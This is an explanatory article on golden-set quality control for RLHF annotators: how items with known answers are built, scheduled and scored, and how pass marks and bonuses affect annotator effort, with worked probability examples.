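# Golden-set quality control in human feedback annotation: what it catches and what it cannot detect

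## What annotators do and how their work goes wrong

Golden-set quality control checks the people who label data by mixing items with known answers into their ordinary work and counting how often each worker gets them right. The method comes from simple tasks such as tagging photographs. AI developers now apply it to a harder task, in which people read a model's output and judge how good it is. Training a model on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who make them are called annotators, and they are often contractors who work through a data company such as Scale AI. Recent models still depend on annotators. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the technical document released with the model), as ConductAtlas quotes it, lists preference selection and safety evaluation among their jobs.

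### From a prompt to a reward model

The basic unit of the work is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two model responses. The annotator picks the better response. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert uses the example of a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Two models each return a poem about a fish in a bowl. One rhymes neatly and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart, while the other is looser and plays on a goldfish's three-second memory. There is no factually correct choice between them. The annotator reads the developer's instructions, which can run to pages, then reads the poems and clicks on one.

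The dataset records each comparison as a row containing the prompt, the two responses, and a label Z, which is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. The row doesn't show whether the annotator read the second response to the end.

The developer uses many such rows to train a reward model, a model that predicts which response people prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r. To turn two scores into a prediction, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for comparing things in pairs:

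```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))
```

Suppose the reward model gives poem A a score of 2 and poem B a score of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' labels more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the annotator picked A, the penalty is 0.31 and the scores move a little further apart. If the annotator picked B, the penalty is 1.31 and the push in the other direction is about 2.7 times as strong. A label the model rated unlikely therefore changes the model more than one it rated likely, whether the label reflects insight or a misclick.

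The developer then trains the language model itself to write responses that earn high scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early OpenAI project in which annotators chose among four responses instead of two. The project used at most 60,000 labels to train the reward model and ran two million rounds of practice against it. That is more than thirty rounds for each human judgment, so an error in the judgments can affect the language model's training many times.

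### Why a bad model does not lead back to one annotator

A developer cannot use the finished model's performance to identify which annotators labeled poorly and stop paying them. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to monitor and pay annotators, explains why. Developers pool each person's labels with everyone else's, often add labels produced by an AI system, and then score the finished model on dozens of measures, none of which is tied to an individual annotator.

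The problem is worse because each annotator supplies a small share of the labels. Suppose an annotator contributes 1,000 labels (about a week's work, in an illustration by Liu and colleagues) to a set of 60,000 and flips a coin on half of them. A coin flip matches the careful answer half the time, so about 250 labels come out different, or 0.4% of the set. When Ziegler and colleagues doubled their labels from 30,000 to 60,000, judges preferred summaries from the model with more labels 62% of the time on news articles. On Reddit posts the figure was only 40%, which the team attributed largely to noise. If the final comparison can fail to show a benefit from 30,000 extra labels, it is unlikely to reveal the effect of 250 bad ones. The developer could in principle retrain without one annotator's labels and look for a difference, but results vary between training runs anyway, and the test would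 have to be repeated for every annotator.

Evidence of poor labeling also comes late. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during training and often noticed a drop in label quality only after the run had finished. By the time Scale AI identified a poor worker, some of that worker's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

A bad model doesn't prove that the labels were bad, either. In the same project, the annotators gave good labels, following an instruction to rate sexually explicit text very low, but a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The model was therefore trained to produce text that would get the lowest ratings, and it wrote explicit text from any starting point. A developer who wants to know about the annotators has to look at their labels directly, preferably while they are still working.

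### Five kinds of poor work

Liu and colleagues cite findings that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noisy. "Noise" here covers several faults that have different causes and do different damage.

Random clicking is the simplest failure. Liu and colleagues model it with one number, the commitment rate η, which is the share of items that an annotator judges with care. On the rest, the annotator flips a coin. In the example of the two poems, if 73% of careful annotators prefer A but 40% of all labels are coin flips, A's share falls to 64%, and the score gap that fits the data shrinks from 1 to about 0.57. The reward model then predicts a weaker preference for A, but it still ranks A above B, and the developer can repair some of the damage by buying more labels.

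A shortcut rule does more harm. An annotator who uses one applies a stable surface rule, such as picking the longer response, instead of judging the content. If the same 40% of labels come from people who pick the longer poem, and B is longer, A's share drops to 44% and the reward model now ranks B first. More labels from the same people would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong order. Ziegler and colleagues suspected a rule of this type when their annotators favoured summaries that copied whole sentences, since copying is quick to check.

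Annotators who misread their instructions can work carefully and still give wrong answers. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for the "most positive and happy" continuation of a story, they also told annotators to treat offensive content as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful. Someone who missed that line could read every continuation closely and still make the same mistake each time. The developer may well be at fault. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, names unclear instructions as a cause of both systematic bias and low quality. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that even the word "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each can apply their own reading with perfect consistency, so checking whether annotators contradict themselves won't reveal the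 problem.

An annotator may also lack the expertise to judge an answer. For example, one of two answers about whether two medicines are safe to combine may contain an error that a pharmacist would spot but most people would not. An annotator who has read both answers in full and understood the task can still judge only what a layperson can see, such as fluency or a confident tone. Because expertise varies by subject, the same person's labels may be excellent on holiday plans and nearly worthless on pharmacology, so any single grade for the annotator is misleading.

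The newest problem is annotators who paste the pair into a chatbot and submit its choice. Such a label may be sensible, even better than a tired person's, but the developer paid for human judgment and received a model's, with whatever preferences that model has. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who run online studies about whether they had observed workers using language models, what signs suggested it, and what they did with the suspect data. Using a model is not a fault in itself if the developer knows which labels it made. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and AI labelling, openly had language models label pairs and gave them the human annotators' guideline, minus the sentences about using language models.

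### Satisficing

Random clicking, shortcut rules and pasted chatbot answers all save effort. Survey researchers were studying this kind of behaviour decades ago. Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, proposed that when the best answer to a survey question would take substantial mental effort, some respondents give a satisfactory one instead. He called this satisficing, a term from Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s on people who settle for a good-enough choice.

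Krosnick distinguished two degrees of satisficing. In the milder one, the respondent searches memory and weighs what turns up, but incompletely or with a bias. In the stronger one, the respondent does neither. Respondents who satisfice may pick the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever the question asserts, or give much the same rating to a list of quite different things. When comparing a preference pair, a mild satisficer might read the first response properly and skim the second. A strong one might choose by length, by position on the screen, or arbitrarily, and in both cases the label would look the same as one made carefully.

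Satisficing becomes more likely as the respondent's ability or motivation falls and as the task gets harder. The effect of difficulty matters for quality control because it means that satisficing depends on the item as well as the person. The same annotator may weigh an easy pair fully and skimp on the hard one that follows. Liu and colleagues ignore this variation by holding η constant across all items, an openly stated simplification that makes their mathematics tractable.

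*Cascading Biases* (2022) applied the idea of satisficing from surveys to data annotation. It studied people who write multiple-choice questions about a text, and treated short questions and little time spent on the task as signs of satisficing. These are only signs, since a fast worker may just be good at the job.

Lack of effort probably does not explain every inconsistent rating. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, three times on a 100-point scale and had given it 10, 50 and 100. They interpreted this as a non-attitude, the survey researchers' term for an answer from someone who has no opinion to report. That interpretation is an inference from the content, since a greeting gives people little to prefer, and careless rating would look the same. But they also report that such contradictions persist among annotators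 who pass attention checks and answer consistently on unambiguous items.

### Golden items and attention checks

An attention check is an item that tells the annotator which answer to give, such as an instruction in the middle of a paragraph to select "Message 2". It shows whether the annotator read the text. *I understand your perspective* (2026) had crowdworkers choose the more persuasive of two messages. It included two simple attention checks because the survey platform required them, and excluded everyone who failed. Annotators could pass these checks without making any judgment about persuasion.

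A golden item is an item with a known answer, placed among ordinary items to test the annotator, who answers the same question about it as about the others. A project's golden items make up its golden set. The practice grew out of crowdsourcing, in which a company gives small tasks to many strangers over a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of some 250 papers, explains that the buyer knows little about the workers' skills or motives and so has to check their output, for example by comparing it with a ground truth. For labelling photographs or transcribing speech, a ground truth is usually not hard to get.

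Human feedback projects adopted the method almost immediately. In a 2019 project by Ziegler and colleagues, Scale AI mixed the real items with "benchmark" items on which several trusted annotators had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on the benchmarks. OpenAI used a related test when hiring for the project described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), selecting annotators partly by how well their labels agreed with the researchers' own.

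### Which items can have an answer key

Some items have answers that can be checked objectively. A mathematics problem has a correct result, and code passes its tests or fails them. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in all lowercase. A few lines of code can check which of two responses followed that instruction.

Other items have a right answer that takes work to find. The example of the two medicines is one. Another is the accuracy of a summary, which a person can establish only by checking every statement against the source. Ziegler and colleagues checked the accuracy of their models' summaries themselves, for 30 articles from each dataset.

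Careful people also disagree about some items, such as the goldfish poems, and an expert's verdict on these is one more opinion. Ziegler and colleagues, who had designed the task and had good reason to do it properly, picked the same best response out of four only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. An "unverifiable item" is one that has no answer key and for which none can be made cheaply. This includes the poems and most questions that only an expert could settle.

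A clear pair is a preference pair on which nearly all careful annotators agree. It can serve as a golden item even if no fact decides which response is better, because the agreement can replace an answer key. A close pair is one on which careful annotators disagree. Close pairs seem to be very common. Liu and colleagues found that in three of four preference datasets the preference was vague for most pairs, although some of their estimates came from reward models rather than from polling people. Ordinary training also produces close pairs, because the responses being compared often come from the same model and resemble each other.

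## Building a golden set

To build a golden set, a developer has to find suitable items, settle their answers and decide how often annotators will see them. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) includes a checklist for researchers to report how they selected their golden items, how often the items appeared and what score got a worker removed. Developers of language models often disclose less. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists agreement with the designers' own "gold label" answers as one way to validate annotations, and adds that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all. Much of the detailed evidence therefore comes from crowdsourcing projects on other tasks, such as rating captions or marking faces in photographs.

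### Where the items and their answers come from

The most direct method is to take ordinary items and have experts answer them. For *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labeled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, the researchers drew about 400 texts at random, 5% of the corpus, and two language experts reviewed the answers. Golden items drawn at random resemble the rest of the work. With preference pairs, though, a random draw would also include many close pairs, for which an expert's answer can't be treated as the correct one.

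The alternative is to pick easy cases by hand. *SemStyle* (2018), a system that writes image captions in a chosen style, started with a few questions judged to be clear exemplars, then added ordinary questions on which all three annotators had given the same answer. *Quranic Audio Dataset* (2024), a collection of recitations by non-Arabic speakers, expanded a first batch of expert-labelled control tasks in the same way. Adding questions this way costs almost nothing, because the project has already paid for the answers.

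However, three matching answers are weak evidence when there are only two options. If careful annotators split 60–40 on a preference pair, three of them will all pick the same response 28% of the time, and in nearly a quarter of those cases that response will be the one the minority prefers. Requiring five matching answers cuts the 28% to about 9% and still keeps 77% of the pairs on which 95% of careful annotators agree.

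Agreement also can't supply knowledge that the annotators lack. If three laypeople miss the error in an answer about combining medicines and the item is promoted, their mistake becomes the answer key, and a pharmacist who catches the error will be marked wrong. Machine raters raise a similar problem. Potato's *Quality Control Features*, the documentation of an annotation tool that can promote items automatically, explains that Potato leaves them out of the count because tools that share a reference database make the same mistakes. Potato also doesn't grade people on items that their own answers helped promote.

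When no fact decides the answer, a developer can pay to poll many annotators. *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022) needed videos with reliable quality ratings and found no suitable ones in existing databases, so it ran a pilot study on 90 videos and chose five that covered a wide range of quality. For preference pairs, a developer could show each candidate pair to perhaps twenty careful annotators and keep only the pairs on which nearly all of them agree. This would be expensive because most candidates would fail.

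### Programmatic gold

A golden item works best the first time an annotator sees it. The *SemStyle* project never showed one to the same worker twice, so the size of the golden set limited how many tasks a worker could do. If one item in every twenty is golden, an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week would use up about 1,300 golden items in six months, more than most developers could ask experts to write.

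Oleson and colleagues (2011) proposed generating gold items with software, a method they called programmatic gold. It starts from items that already have trusted answers. A person reviews past work to find the mistakes that annotators tend to make, and chooses alterations that would catch each one. Software then applies those alterations to many of the solved items. Because the developer knows the original answer and what the software changed, the correct answer to each altered item is also known.

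Suppose annotators on a summarization project often fail to check numbers against the source. Software could take a summary that experts have found accurate, change "300 jobs" to "3,000 jobs", and pair the two versions. The unaltered summary is better, and the pair tests whether annotators check the number. Both versions are equally fluent and nearly the same length, so someone who judges by fluency or length can only guess.

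*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that Oleson and colleagues found the method can raise the ratio of golden to ordinary questions and yield high-quality data without raising costs. That result predates RLHF, and it should carry over best to faults that someone can insert on purpose, such as a wrong figure or a broken instruction. Altering a poem is riskier, because deleting a line might improve it and make the answer key wrong. The method also tests only for mistakes that someone thought of in advance.

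A related design needs no answer key. In *QAScore* (2022), crowdworkers rated questions that software had written about a passage, a task with no known correct ratings. Each batch of twenty contained eleven ordinary questions and nine for quality control, some repeats and others deliberately worsened versions. A worker who reads the questions should rate a worsened version lower than the original, whatever their own standards. Workers who passed usually spent longer on a batch than those who failed, but the checks used nearly half of the paid ratings.

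### Choosing pairs with a reward model

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to *How Humans Help LLMs*, derives two criteria for choosing preference pairs as golden items from a model of how annotators respond to monitoring.

A golden item should have an answer that careful people don't dispute. Two short histories of the bed, both running from simple ancient platforms to modern mattresses, would make a poor golden pair. An annotator who compares them carefully may choose either, so you can't tell from the choice whether the annotator compared them at all. The problem is milder when most people lean one way. If 73% of careful annotators prefer the first of two responses, a careful annotator will match the key on about 15 of 20 such pairs and a coin-flipper on about 10. With pairs on which 98% agree, the careful annotator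 will match on 19 or 20, which makes the two much easier to tell apart.

The other criterion is that golden items should resemble the ordinary ones, with the same format and the same mix of topics, lengths and styles. Otherwise annotators may treat them differently. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a study in which crowdworkers chose between two answers about video footage, does not meet this criterion, because a tenth of its items were trivial questions. These look so unlike real comparisons that a worker could spot them and take care over them alone.

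To find pairs that meet both criteria, Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model that already exists. It scores both responses in every pair awaiting annotation, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability p that people prefer response A. A second formula measures how far p is from an even split:

```
c = 2 × |p - 1/2|
```

The result, c, is 0 when the reward model scores the two responses equally and approaches 1 when it gives one of them a nearly 100% probability of being better. The goldfish poems, with scores of 2 and 1, have p = 0.73 and therefore c = 0.46. A three-point gap would give p = 0.95 and c = 0.91. The algorithm ranks all the pairs by c and takes the top n, which are the pairs with the widest score gaps. Human experts can then review these pairs and discard any that look doubtful.

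The candidates come from the data that annotators are about to label, so they match its format and subject matter. But they don't cover its full range of difficulty, because taking the top n leaves out the close pairs.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested whether a reward model's predictions are more likely to be correct when it is more certain. They ran a large model from the Skywork family on six labelled preference datasets and compared its predictions with the labels for all pairs, the most certain half and the most certain tenth. Agreement rose with certainty, and in the top tenth it exceeded 90% for most of the datasets. Two other reward models showed a similar pattern.

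The result is somewhat less impressive because some of the recorded labels were not human judgments of close calls. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset. From PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response and counted the safe one as preferred. They also dropped ties from a third dataset. However, a golden set needs only a small part of the top tenth. The top tenth of 60,000 pairs is 6,000, and a golden set might use 100 of them. Agreement among those 100 is probably higher than across the whole top tenth, although the test did not measure it.

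Even at 90% agreement, up to one key in ten differs from the recorded label, and the agreement rate doesn't show which of the two is wrong, so the expert filter matters. If earlier annotators favoured longer answers, the reward model may confidently choose the longer answer in a pair even when it is worse. An expert is more likely to notice this when reading the pair without seeing the model's choice than when merely approving that choice.

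### How many, and how often

A short test misjudges some annotators. Suppose a project requires 70% accuracy after ten golden items, the minimum in a sample configuration for Potato. An annotator whose true accuracy on such items is 80% will fail 12% of the time by chance, and one whose true accuracy is 60% will pass 38% of the time. With fifty golden items and the same requirement, those figures drop to 3% and 10%. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated a whole project with 31 workers and 1,000 two-choice questions, and every method of choosing workers did better as the number of control questions rose.

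Each golden item also takes a paid judgment away from an item without a known answer. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied this trade-off in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, for workers who estimate quantities such as prices. Their rule of thumb, as Hettiachchi and colleagues report it, is that when the buyer judges workers by control questions alone, the number of control questions should equal the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. A worker who provides 100 labels would get 10 control questions (10%), and one who provides 10,000 would get 100 (1%). The share falls because a worker's reliability needs estimating only once if it stays the same.

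Annotators may become more or less careful over time, so a long project has reason to keep testing at a steadier rate. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends that at least 5% of items be golden, and more if the annotators are inexperienced or many items need no label. For preference data, Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest a set of between a few tens and a hundred items, and warn that too few leave the system open to attack by annotators. A project can use a higher rate if its budget allows. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), where annotators judged arguments singly and in pairs, at least a fifth of each person's judgments were on hidden test questions.

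The timing of golden items matters as well as their number. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) placed two golden recordings at random positions in every set of tasks. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried a schedule that started dense and then thinned out. Golden items came at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on along the Fibonacci sequence, and after fifty tasks the rate dropped to one in twenty. Over 100 tasks, 11% of the items were golden, compared with 20% when every fifth item is golden. The early golden items come when the developer knows least about the worker and the worker has most to learn about the task.

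### Hidden and visible golden items

Annotators can learn from a golden item only if someone tells them the result. By default, Potato doesn't show annotators their results, so the developer can measure accuracy without influencing how they work. Other projects also use golden items to teach. The *MultiProSE* project told annotators about their mistakes on golden texts, and the argument-quality project alerted its annotators whenever they failed a test question. Hettiachchi and colleagues call golden items with immediate feedback "visible gold", although workers don't know an item is golden until they have answered it.

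In a 2021 experiment, researchers asked crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to draw a box around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs each contained between one and fourteen faces. For each face, the researchers divided the area where the worker's box and the correct box overlapped by the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero. They measured quality by the average of these scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. After a golden photograph, workers saw their score for each face and the correct boxes next to their own.

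| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No golden items | 73.7 |
| Visible gold, all at the start | 75.5 |
| Visible gold, one for every four ordinary tasks | 75.5 |
| Visible gold, Fibonacci schedule | 75.7 |
| Fibonacci schedule with score banner, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

The final version scored 5.6 points above the baseline, a relative gain of 7.5%. This gain can't all be attributed to feedback. The simple schedules gained about two points, and even they included a warning that people who did poor work would lose future tasks. The larger gain came when the researchers added a banner with the worker's running score, two levels of bonus, and a rule that blocked people who had a low average and failed three golden photographs in a row. Many workers also left after a few tasks once they met visible gold. The researchers welcomed this, but part of the gain may reflect who stayed. And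 since the baseline had no golden items, the experiment doesn't show whether visible items work better than hidden ones.

The schedule of golden items made little difference to average quality, but it affected whether quality declined. Work got worse over time in the baseline and when all the golden items came at the start, but stayed steady when they continued to appear. A developer who trains annotators thoroughly in the first hour and never tests them again should therefore expect some decline, at least on tasks as repetitive as this one.

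It's harder to give useful feedback on preference pairs. The worker in the face study could see that a box was too wide, but an annotator who is told only that response B was better has to guess why. Hettiachchi and colleagues expect complex tasks to need explanations along with the answers. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021) note in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* that the choice of examples can also skew later work. If the longer response wins in most of the visible items, the feedback may teach annotators to favor length, a shortcut the developer wants to prevent. A developer can balance the visible items for length and position, and keep a separate hidden group for measurement.

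### Wrong keys and retired items

An error in the answer key hurts the best annotators most. Suppose one of ten golden items has the wrong answer marked as correct. A careful annotator who would have scored ten now scores nine, while someone guessing between two options still expects to score five. The damage is worse under a strict rule. *Beyond Labels* (2026), a study of how people select and rank words, excluded every participant who missed a single golden item, on the grounds that each had an unambiguous answer. If one answer in such a key were wrong, the rule would remove everyone who answered that item correctly.

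When annotators often miss a golden item, its answer key may be wrong. *SemStyle* reports revising or removing a few golden questions that workers consistently got wrong, even though the questions had been picked as clear exemplars. Potato shows administrators which golden items annotators miss most often. A high failure rate alone doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because the item may just be hard. If annotators who do well on the other golden items agree on the same "wrong" answer, the key is suspect. If they split evenly, the item is probably a close pair and shouldn't be in the golden set.

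Appeals from annotators can explain why they failed a golden item, which failure counts don't show. An annotator might point out, for example, that the response marked as better contains a factual error that the expert missed. Some workers on the *SemStyle* project successfully challenged the original answers. Annotators can do this only if they know which item was golden and what the key said, so they can't challenge hidden items. Hettiachchi and colleagues regard the chance to appeal as an advantage of visible gold and recommend giving workers a way to flag a faulty question. A successful appeal should lead to a corrected key and new scores for everyone who has already answered the item, some of whom may have lost pay or access to the project because of it.

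Even items with correct keys can later need review or replacement. If the developer changes the instructions, for example by telling annotators to prefer shorter answers, the keys that experts settled under the old instructions need review. Annotators also come to recognise the items in a small pool that a project keeps reusing, so old items need replacing, but then people who join at different times take different tests. Potato handles a similar problem by listing each annotator's results on the original expert-labelled items separately from those on items promoted later. Everyone shares the same original pool, so its results allow a fairer comparison between annotators.

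## Scoring annotators and tying pay to the score

An annotator's golden score is the share of golden items on which their answer matches the key. Developers use it to decide whom to keep, whose other labels to trust and sometimes how much to pay. They want to know how often the annotator judges with care, but the score is only indirect evidence of that.

### The commitment-rate model

Liu and colleagues describe an annotator by the commitment rate η and treat every item judged without care as a coin flip. On golden items, this model gives a short formula for accuracy. If a is the accuracy of someone who takes care over every item, then

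```
accuracy = η × a + (1 - η) × 1/2
```

Suppose a is 95%, since even careful people sometimes misclick or disagree with the key. A fully committed annotator (η = 1) gets 95% of golden items right, and a random clicker (η = 0) gets 50%. Someone with η = 0.8 gets 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%. That person guesses on a fifth of the items but loses only nine points of accuracy, because half of the guesses are right.

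A developer can also rearrange the formula to estimate η from a score:

```
η = (2 × accuracy - 1) / (2 × a - 1)
```

An annotator who gets 17 of 20 golden items right has an accuracy of 85% and an estimated η of 0.78. This estimate is rough: one misclick changes it by 0.11, and the standard error with 20 items is about 0.17 for an annotator whose true η is 0.8.

The estimate also mixes effort with ability. A layperson who reads every response in full but gets 86% of the golden items right has the same expected score as an expert who guesses on a fifth of them. A bonus might persuade the expert to guess less, but the layperson needs training or an easier subject.

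Liu, Cai and colleagues describe a second version of carelessness, in which the annotator looks at every pair but less closely. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between the two scores multiplied by a number θ between 0 and 1:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-θ × (r_A - r_B)))
```

At θ = 1 the annotator chooses as careful people do, and at θ = 0 at random. At θ = 0.5, the annotator gets a pair right 81% of the time if 95% of careful annotators would get it right, and 99% of the time if 99.99% of them would. Very clear golden items therefore catch people who skip items much better than they catch people who skim them. Pairs on which about 92% of careful annotators agree are the most informative for detecting slight skimming. Real annotators probably do some of both. The examples below use the coin-flip version because it is easier to calculate with.

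Both versions apply only to choices between two responses. Annotators sometimes write or edit responses, as they did for Meta's Llama 3, and no answer key can list every good response. Liu, Cai and colleagues model the quality of this work as a grade that varies around the annotator's effort, but someone still has to assign the grade. An expert interviewed for *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* called quality control for open-ended text "almost near to impossible to achieve", because there is no golden data to compare it with.

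### Choosing a pass mark

Most projects use a pass mark to turn the score into a decision. The table shows how often four kinds of annotator would pass a test of 20 golden items at three pass marks, again assuming that annotators are 95% accurate when careful.

| Commitment rate η | Accuracy | Pass at 14 of 20 | Pass at 16 of 20 | Pass at 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random clicker) | 50% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
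| 0.5 | 72.5% | 70% | 32% | 5.8% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 98% | 86% | 46% |
| 1 (fully careful) | 95% | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 92% |

A pass mark of 16 stops nearly every random clicker and fails only about three careful annotators in a thousand. However, someone who guesses on a fifth of the items still passes 86% of the time. Raising the mark to 18 catches that person more than half the time, but it also fails about 75 careful annotators in a thousand.

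How much this matters depends on how common carelessness is. Suppose a company has 1,000 annotators, of whom 900 are fully careful and 100 have η = 0.5. With a pass mark of 16, it fails about 68 careless annotators and two careful ones. With a pass mark of 18, it fails about 94 careless annotators and 68 careful ones. If it dismissed everyone who failed at 18, more than 40% of them would be careful annotators.

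Repeated tests increase wrongful dismissals. If the company tests everyone weekly and removes anyone who fails once, a pass mark of 16 will remove 6.5% of fully careful annotators within six months, and a pass mark of 18 will remove 87%. The company can avoid most of these errors by combining several weeks of results before it decides. With 100 golden items and a pass mark of 90, a fully careful annotator passes 99% of the time, while one with η = 0.8 passes only 16% of the time. But a careless annotator may keep working for weeks while the results accumulate.

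Even 100 golden items aren't enough for finer distinctions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a company that expects annotators to take care over 95% of items and penalizes those who take care over less than 80%. Those rates correspond to accuracies of about 93% and 86% on golden items. To tell them apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction, the company would need roughly 220 golden items per annotator, more than many golden sets contain. With fewer, it has to accept more errors or try to detect only gross carelessness.

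Annotators can't easily tell a fair dismissal from an unlucky one. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a data company. The user complained that people "tried to cheat and scam the system" and then protested about losing their access and pay. Some of those people may well have cheated, but any test with a pass mark also removes some honest workers, whose protests would sound the same.

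### What the pattern of errors reveals

The total score does not show which items the annotator missed, which is useful to know. Random clicking spreads errors across the golden set, while a misread instruction concentrates them on the items where that instruction matters.

Ziegler and colleagues told their annotators to treat offensive text as negative even when its tone is cheerful. If five of 20 golden items depend on this rule, a careful annotator who missed it will get those five wrong and nearly all of the other 15 right, for a total of about 14. Someone with η just under 0.5 would typically score the same, and both would fail with a pass mark of 16. But five errors distributed at random among the 20 items would fall on exactly those five only about once in 15,500 times.

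The developer can explain the rule to the annotator who misread it, find the earlier items where the rule applied, and ask for new labels on only those items. But any of the earlier labels from the annotator who clicked at random may be wrong. If many annotators miss the same five items and the key is right, the developer should rewrite the instruction instead of correcting people one at a time.

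A score far below half is evidence of careful work, because an annotator clicking at random would get one or fewer of 20 items right only about once in 50,000 tests. An annotator who scores that low has almost certainly misunderstood the task in a consistent way, perhaps by choosing the worse response each time. The developer may be able to recover those labels by reversing them.

Shortcut rules also leave a pattern in an annotator's results, provided the golden set includes cases where the rule fails. If the longer response is better in ten of the 20 items and worse in the other ten, an annotator who always picks the longer one will get the first ten right and the other ten wrong, a score below any sensible pass mark. But if the longer response is better in 16 of the 20, the same annotator will meet a pass mark of 16 every time.

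To look for patterns like these, the developer needs several golden items for each rule or subject. With only one item on offensive text, it could not tell a misreading from a misclick.

### The experiment on Prolific

The calculations so far assume that people who do well on golden items also do well on the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this assumption with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Each annotator chose the safer response in nine pairs of responses to potentially harmful requests, such as how to smuggle weapons through customs. Two of the nine pairs were checks.

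The checks for 45 of the annotators were golden items, two very clear pairs chosen with the help of a reward model. The other 45 saw the same two pairs as attention checks, with an added sentence that told them which response to select. Everyone received a base payment and knew that they would get a bonus of half that amount only if they answered the check questions correctly. They also knew that the check questions looked similar to the others.

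The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven items between annotators who got both checks right and those who missed at least one.

| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of check separated better annotators from worse ones, and golden items seemed to do it more sharply. One likely reason is that a golden item requires the same judgment as the ordinary items. An attention check tests whether the annotator noticed an added instruction, and in this experiment the instruction could conflict with the task. As reproduced in the paper, one pair of responses about using social media to make an ex-partner feel bad came with an instruction to select the harmful response. An annotator who compared the responses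 carefully but overlooked the instruction would have chosen the safe one and failed the check.

The advantage of golden items over attention checks is far from certain, though. Over seven items, the differences of 11.1 and 7.0 points amount to about 0.8 and 0.5 of an item per person. The gap between them would have a standard error of around five points even if each group of 45 had split evenly between passes and failures, so chance could easily produce it. Two checks are also a weak test, because a random clicker passes both a quarter of the time and someone with 95% accuracy misses at least one about 10% of the time. The passing and failing groups therefore each probably contained some people who belonged in the other.

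The other seven items had fairly clear answers too. The researchers kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%, so that they could measure accuracy reliably. The experiment therefore shows that golden items can predict performance on other clear pairs, but it didn't test close ones. It also ran for only nine items, which leaves little time for boredom or fatigue. Because everyone was offered the same bonus, the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

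### Why a bonus can reduce effort

Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Harris, which found that positive incentives tied to golden items improved workers' accuracy. But the design of the reward matters, because annotators can adjust their effort to it.

The simplest scheme is a base payment plus a bonus for anyone who reaches the pass mark. Economists call this a binary contract, because there are only two possible payments. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week and can earn a weekly bonus of $200. Taking care over another 100 of those pairs raises η by 0.1 and requires an hour of effort, which the annotator values at $10. The table shows, for several levels of commitment, the chance of earning the bonus and its average value minus the cost of the effort.

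| Commitment rate η | Chance of bonus, 16 of 20 | Average net gain | Chance of bonus, 80 of 100 | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 69% | $69 | 70% | $71 |
| 0.8 | 86% | $92 | 96% | $113 |
| 0.9 | 96% | $103 | over 99.9% | $110 |
| 1 | 99.7% | $99 | nearly 100% | $100 |

With 20 golden items, the best of these choices for the annotator is η = 0.9, because raising commitment from 0.9 to 1 would cost $10 and add only about $7 to the expected bonus. If the company uses 100 golden items and keeps the mark at 80%, the best choice falls to 0.8, because the more accurate test makes it safer to stay just above the mark. The annotator still has a 96% chance of the bonus, but the company pays for five times as many golden items and gets less careful work.

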